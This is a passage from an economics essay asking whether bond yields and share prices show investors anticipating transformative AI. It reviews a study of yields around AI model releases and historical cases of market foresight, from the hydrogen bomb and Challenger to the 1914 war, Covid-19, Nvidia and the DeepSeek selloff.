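Open models tend to be less advanced, and many come from China, so openness might not be the cause. Björkegren also split the releases by the model's performance, by its distance from the best model at the time and by whether Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved closer. None of these splits consistently explained the changes in yields. Among the open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference.

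The Metaculus result seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, who found declines only around faster releases. The samples may explain this, since combining open and closed models could hide an effect that exists only for closed ones. Among closed models alone, Björkegren found larger declines when the forecast date for AGI moved earlier, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

He offers several interpretations. Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains more widely. On that view, a closed release could make many people expect to be poorer and save more, while an open release would make them expect to be richer. Alternatively, open models may lead more companies to borrow, because they can then build and run their own AI systems. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

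Forecasts of AGI moved in much the same way around open and closed releases, so yields should have moved in the same direction around both if they track how soon investors expect AGI. The pattern gives little support to that idea, though it could still reflect beliefs about who will benefit from AI.

The pattern could well be a coincidence. Google released Gemma 1.1, a minor update to a small open model, on 9 April 2024. The next day, a US inflation report came in above forecasts and Treasury yields jumped. The regression gives this release the same weight as a major new model such as Meta's Llama 3, which came out nine days later. Llama 3's window also includes the inflation report. Björkegren found that the pattern persisted when he left out one or two releases of each kind, though the gap sometimes lost significance. But leaving out so few releases doesn't remove the effect of unrelated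 news that falls within many overlapping windows.

Adding up the estimates gives another reason for caution. By the end of the window, the average closed release had lowered the thirty-year yield by 17.6 basis points, and the average open release had raised it by 12.8. Over the whole period, the 24 closed models would have lowered the yield by 4.2 percentage points and the 23 open ones would have raised it by 2.9, while the general trend added about 2, for a net rise of less than one point. This would have required investors to make several very large revisions in opposite directions in under three years, mostly in response to chatbots. The estimates more likely reflect a good deal of unrelated news that fell within the windows.

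## How well markets have foreseen events without precedent

Halperin told Beckworth that markets are "pretty good at predicting the future." His argument depends on this, because low interest rates are little evidence about AI if investors usually miss changes of this kind. Markets have foreseen some major events and been surprised by others. A late price movement counts as a failure only if investors could have known better at the time, so judging each case requires knowing what was public, when prices moved and by how much.

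### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. Engineers there would not tell him which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He looked up the companies that produced each candidate, followed their share prices, and saw that only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. He correctly concluded that the metal was lithium, and RAND made him withdraw the memo in which he said so.

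No copy of Alchian's study survives, so *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed it from newspaper prices. Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, but they did not reach $13 until the following March.

| Date | Share price | What the public had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 | A magazine had speculated in 1952 that bombs might contain lithium |
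| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 | The company's profit for nine months was almost seven times the previous year's |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.88 | The Wall Street Journal had called lithium the key to a new hydrogen bomb |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 | The United States had set off its largest hydrogen explosion yet |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | Half-year profit had nearly doubled |

The Wall Street Journal article appeared on 28 January 1954, a month before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb, and named Lithium Corporation as a producer. Most of the rise in the share price therefore came after people could read about the fuel in a newspaper. The shares gained 49% in January, but a monthly figure can't show how much of that came before the article.

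Newhard thinks secret information gradually spread among investors. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the last months of 1953, the period when Alchian said he had followed the shares. The shares did unusually well from mid-November to mid-December compared with the first seven months of the year. But if the comparison period ends a month earlier, the gain is not statistically significant at the usual level. The rise also began shortly before the company reported its earnings, so some buyers may have known about the profits but not the bomb.

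Alchian could also have been lucky. He had about four metals to choose from, so a random guess would have been right about a quarter of the time. Lithium Corporation's shares also had larger daily swings than the beryllium and thallium producers' shares, which made them more likely to stand out. The case is decent evidence that investors noticed a growing business, but weaker evidence that they uncovered a military secret.

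### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached traders eight minutes later. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) tracks the shares of the four main shuttle contractors through that day. By 11:52 there were so many sell orders for Morton Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in its shares for almost an hour. Shares in the other three contractors fell 5% to 9% at first but recovered most of the loss.

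| Company | Role in the shuttle programme | Change in share price that day | Share of sales from NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.9% | 18% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.3% | 11% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.5% | 12% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.1% | 9% |

The next day's New York Times reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed that the rubber seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold. In June a presidential commission blamed the seals.

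Morton Thiokol depended most on NASA, so its shares might have fallen furthest even if nobody had known whose part had failed. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this dependence explains a fall of about 4.5%, which leaves about seven percentage points to be explained by investors blaming the company. Morton Thiokol lost $200 million in market value, close to their rough estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (1996) also concludes that investors singled out Morton Thiokol, though it dates this to "within days" of the explosion.

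It is unclear how they did so. Morton Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching that morning because of the cold, but Maloney and Mulherin found no record of trades by insiders that day. Everyone who sold the company's shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided a combined loss of only about $114,000.

Morton Thiokol's shares had not behaved unusually around earlier launches, so investors showed no sign of worrying about the seals before the disaster, even though NASA and the company had known of the problem for months. The company had even asked for help with it at an engineering conference in 1985. Investors did not necessarily misjudge the risk, because a 2% chance of losing 12% should lower a share price by only about a quarter of one percent. But the Challenger case only shows how quickly investors can assign blame for a disaster, and does not show how well they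 can foresee one.

### Government bonds in 1914

Investors had long known that a major European war would cause them heavy losses. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes an 1885 article in The Economist that predicted war would depress bond prices everywhere and bring Russia "little else than bankruptcy, possibly accompanied by revolution." In 1899 the financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25% to 50%.

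On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne. The table shows government bond yields over the next five weeks, from *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008).

| Government | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
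| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

By 24 July 1914, the day after Austria sent Serbia the ultimatum that led to the First World War, only Austria's government bond yield had risen by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The earliest warning of financial trouble that Niall Ferguson found in an English-language newspaper was on page 19 of The Times on 22 July. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed closed for five months.

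A few people acted sooner. Ferguson (2020), in *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*, reports that the Hamburg banker Max Warburg began selling right after the assassination. But in London, Lord Rothschild, one of the world's best-informed financiers, on 31 July still believed rumours of a peaceful solution. Investors also misjudged which governments would suffer most. By December, Russian and British bonds had each lost only about 9%, although Russia would default within a few years.

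Part of the explanation may be that investors had become used to false alarms. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the decades before. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a war between the great powers, so investors who sold bonds each time would have regretted it.

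War was not inevitable in early July 1914, so a small market reaction could have been reasonable. But if war would cut the price of a British bond by 25%, even an extra 10% chance of it should have raised the yield from 3.33% to about 3.42%. Instead, the yield fell slightly over the next three weeks. Investors in London apparently saw no more danger than before the assassination.

Investors did better in the late 1930s than in 1914, when they had no world war to remember. Ferguson's 2008 paper describes how they moved their money to protect it as soon as they saw another one coming. But the lessons of 1914 were of limited use, partly because governments controlled capital markets more tightly the second time. Ferguson also suggests, more tentatively, that investors forget a world war after about 25 years. With transformative AI, investors would have no earlier case to remember.

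### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 2% the next day and regained the loss the day after. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If investors had agreed with him and expected war to make shares worthless, prices should have fallen by at least a third.

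Bond prices should have fallen just as far if investors had thought that money would become useless. A one-in-three chance of that would add about four percentage points to a ten-year yield. But the ten-year Treasury yield averaged 3.9% in October, slightly lower than in September.

Investors may have thought war was unlikely, or they may have expected to survive it and wanted safe bonds. Even if they feared extinction, the public part of the crisis lasted only six days, which left them little time to sell bonds and spend the money. Calm prices are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous those days were. A threat from AI that lasted for years would give savers more time to respond.

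Chow and colleagues mention a study of the same crisis, which found that shares in companies based in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit did worse than others. Some investors evidently considered which businesses a war might destroy, even while the market as a whole barely moved. Chow and colleagues consider studies like this one, and the Cold War surveys of nuclear fear and saving, severely limited as evidence about extinction.

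### Covid-19

In January 2020 investors had far more public information than in July 1914. China confirmed on 20 January that the new coronavirus spread between people, and locked down Wuhan three days later. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The S&P 500 fell by about 3% in the second half of January, recovered, and set a record on 19 February, when the United States had 15 confirmed cases, according to Ferguson. Over the next five weeks the index fell by 34%.

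Investors in other assets reacted sooner. Between mid-January and 10 February, the price of oil fell by almost a fifth and the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about a quarter of a percentage point. The economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that in January investors were already avoiding US companies with close ties to China. These investors had priced in trouble for the Chinese economy, but not a pandemic that would close offices and restaurants in New York.

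The January dip could have been a sensible response, since a 10% chance of a 34% fall justifies a fall of 3.4%. The record high in February is harder to defend, because by then the virus had reached about 25 countries. But the index had returned to that level by August, after enormous support from governments and central banks. For someone who planned to hold shares for twenty years, the February price may have been closer to what the shares were worth than the March price.

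### How late investors valued deep learning

In autumn 2012 a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The result was public and persuaded many researchers that deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, would work. Nvidia was worth less than $8 billion at the end of 2012 and about $18 billion three years later. Its share price more than tripled in 2016, as sales of chips for data centres grew rapidly.

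Investors were slow again with language models. OpenAI described GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. Yet in October 2022 Nvidia's shares were two-thirds below their peak of eleven months earlier, largely because interest rates had risen and gamers were buying fewer chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a month later the shares had fallen another 14%. They had doubled by late May 2023, then jumped 24% in a day when Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, about 50% more than analysts expected. Nvidia was worth about $420 billion when ChatGPT came out, and almost nine times as much even after losing a third of its value in autumn 2026.

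Nvidia's value of $8 billion in 2012 may have been reasonable given what investors knew. If they required a return of 10% a year, it was a fair value if they saw a 5% chance that the company would be worth $420 billion ten years later and expected it to be worth nothing otherwise. An investor who believed in AI might also have picked the wrong company. IBM's Watson computer beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM's shares lagged far behind the market over the next decade.

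The delay after 2020 is stronger evidence against markets' foresight, because investors could have studied a working language model by then. A sales forecast caused the largest one-day move in the price.

### Old news and large falls

On 26 December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called V3 and reported that the final training run had cost less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. Nvidia's shares ended that week slightly higher. On Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The shares regained 9% the next day.

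The app's popularity was new, but the cost estimate was a month old and R1 had been out for a week. Investors who feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips could have sold earlier. Investors also disagreed about what the news meant, since cheaper AI might lead people to use more of it and so raise demand for chips.

Old news had moved share prices before. In May 1998, shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed rose from $12 to about $52 in a day after a front-page New York Times article about a possible cancer treatment, even though the journal Nature had published the main result five months earlier.

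In early 2026, investors began to sell shares in companies that AI might replace. On 30 January, Anthropic released add-ons for its Claude Cowork assistant, including one for legal work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal information, fell by roughly 15%. By then, lawyers had been using chatbots to read contracts for years.

On 22 February the research firm Citrini published an essay written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weak demand by automating even more. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% the next day, and some of the software, delivery and payment companies most exposed to the scenario fell much further. Beckworth says only that markets "allegedly" responded to the essay. Investors were also worried about new US tariffs that day, and IBM fell by about 13% after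 Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise old business software.

Halperin saw the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. He also found the essay's story unconvincing, because the income that workers lose has to go to someone, and someone has to buy what the economy produces. If he is right on both points, investors looked years ahead but acted on a faulty argument. The essay described a scenario and reported no new events, so if share prices already reflected public information, the essay should have moved prices only by showing investors what others now feared.

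### What investors priced quickly

Investors reacted fastest when news changed a particular company's prospects over the next few years. They marked down Morton Thiokol within minutes and Thomson Reuters within two trading days. In 1914 and 2020, they took about a month to conclude that almost everything would change. Nvidia is a partial exception, since investors took years to value a single company properly. They could not tell from research results how many chips Nvidia would sell, and they bought heavily once they saw sales figures.

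Markets also did better when somebody already knew the relevant facts, because trading can bring that knowledge into prices. US officials knew they were buying lithium for bombs, and engineers knew about the shuttle's seals. But nobody knew in June 1914 that a world war would begin in August, just as nobody today knows when transformative AI will arrive.

The delays in 1914 and 2020 lasted weeks rather than decades, which is encouraging for Chow and colleagues' argument. If investors treat AI the same way, long-term interest rates should rise once explosive growth or extinction looks imminent, but perhaps only weeks or months beforehand. Low rates would then be fair evidence that transformative AI is not about to arrive, but poor evidence about whether it will arrive in the 2040s. The small falls in yields around model releases are too uncertain to show that bond investors look further ahead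 than this.

Investors can also see a threat years ahead and still underestimate it, as buyers of enslaved people did before the American Civil War.

### The danger of choosing cases in hindsight

People remember Alchian's study because he was right, but his method would have failed in the case of cold fusion. In March 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature with palladium electrodes, and traders bid up the price of palladium. Anyone who used Alchian's method that spring would have concluded that cold fusion worked. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and the price fell back.

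Markets' apparent failures are just as easy to cherry-pick. If investors correctly put the chance of each of twenty disasters at 5%, one will happen on average, and earlier prices will seem to have understated the risk. A fair test would also include disasters that experts predicted and investors ignored, but that did not happen.

Ferguson's 2008 paper warned that investors might be neglecting the risk of nuclear terrorism and cited several experts. Graham Allison, a political scientist, thought that without a change of policy a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city was more likely than not by 2014. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If Garwin had been right, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without one would have been about 2%. No such explosion has happened, and investors who sold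 their shares in 2008 to prepare for one would have missed most of the gains since. The absence of an explosion does not prove that the risk was small, any more than the outbreak of war in 1914 proves that investors should have expected it.
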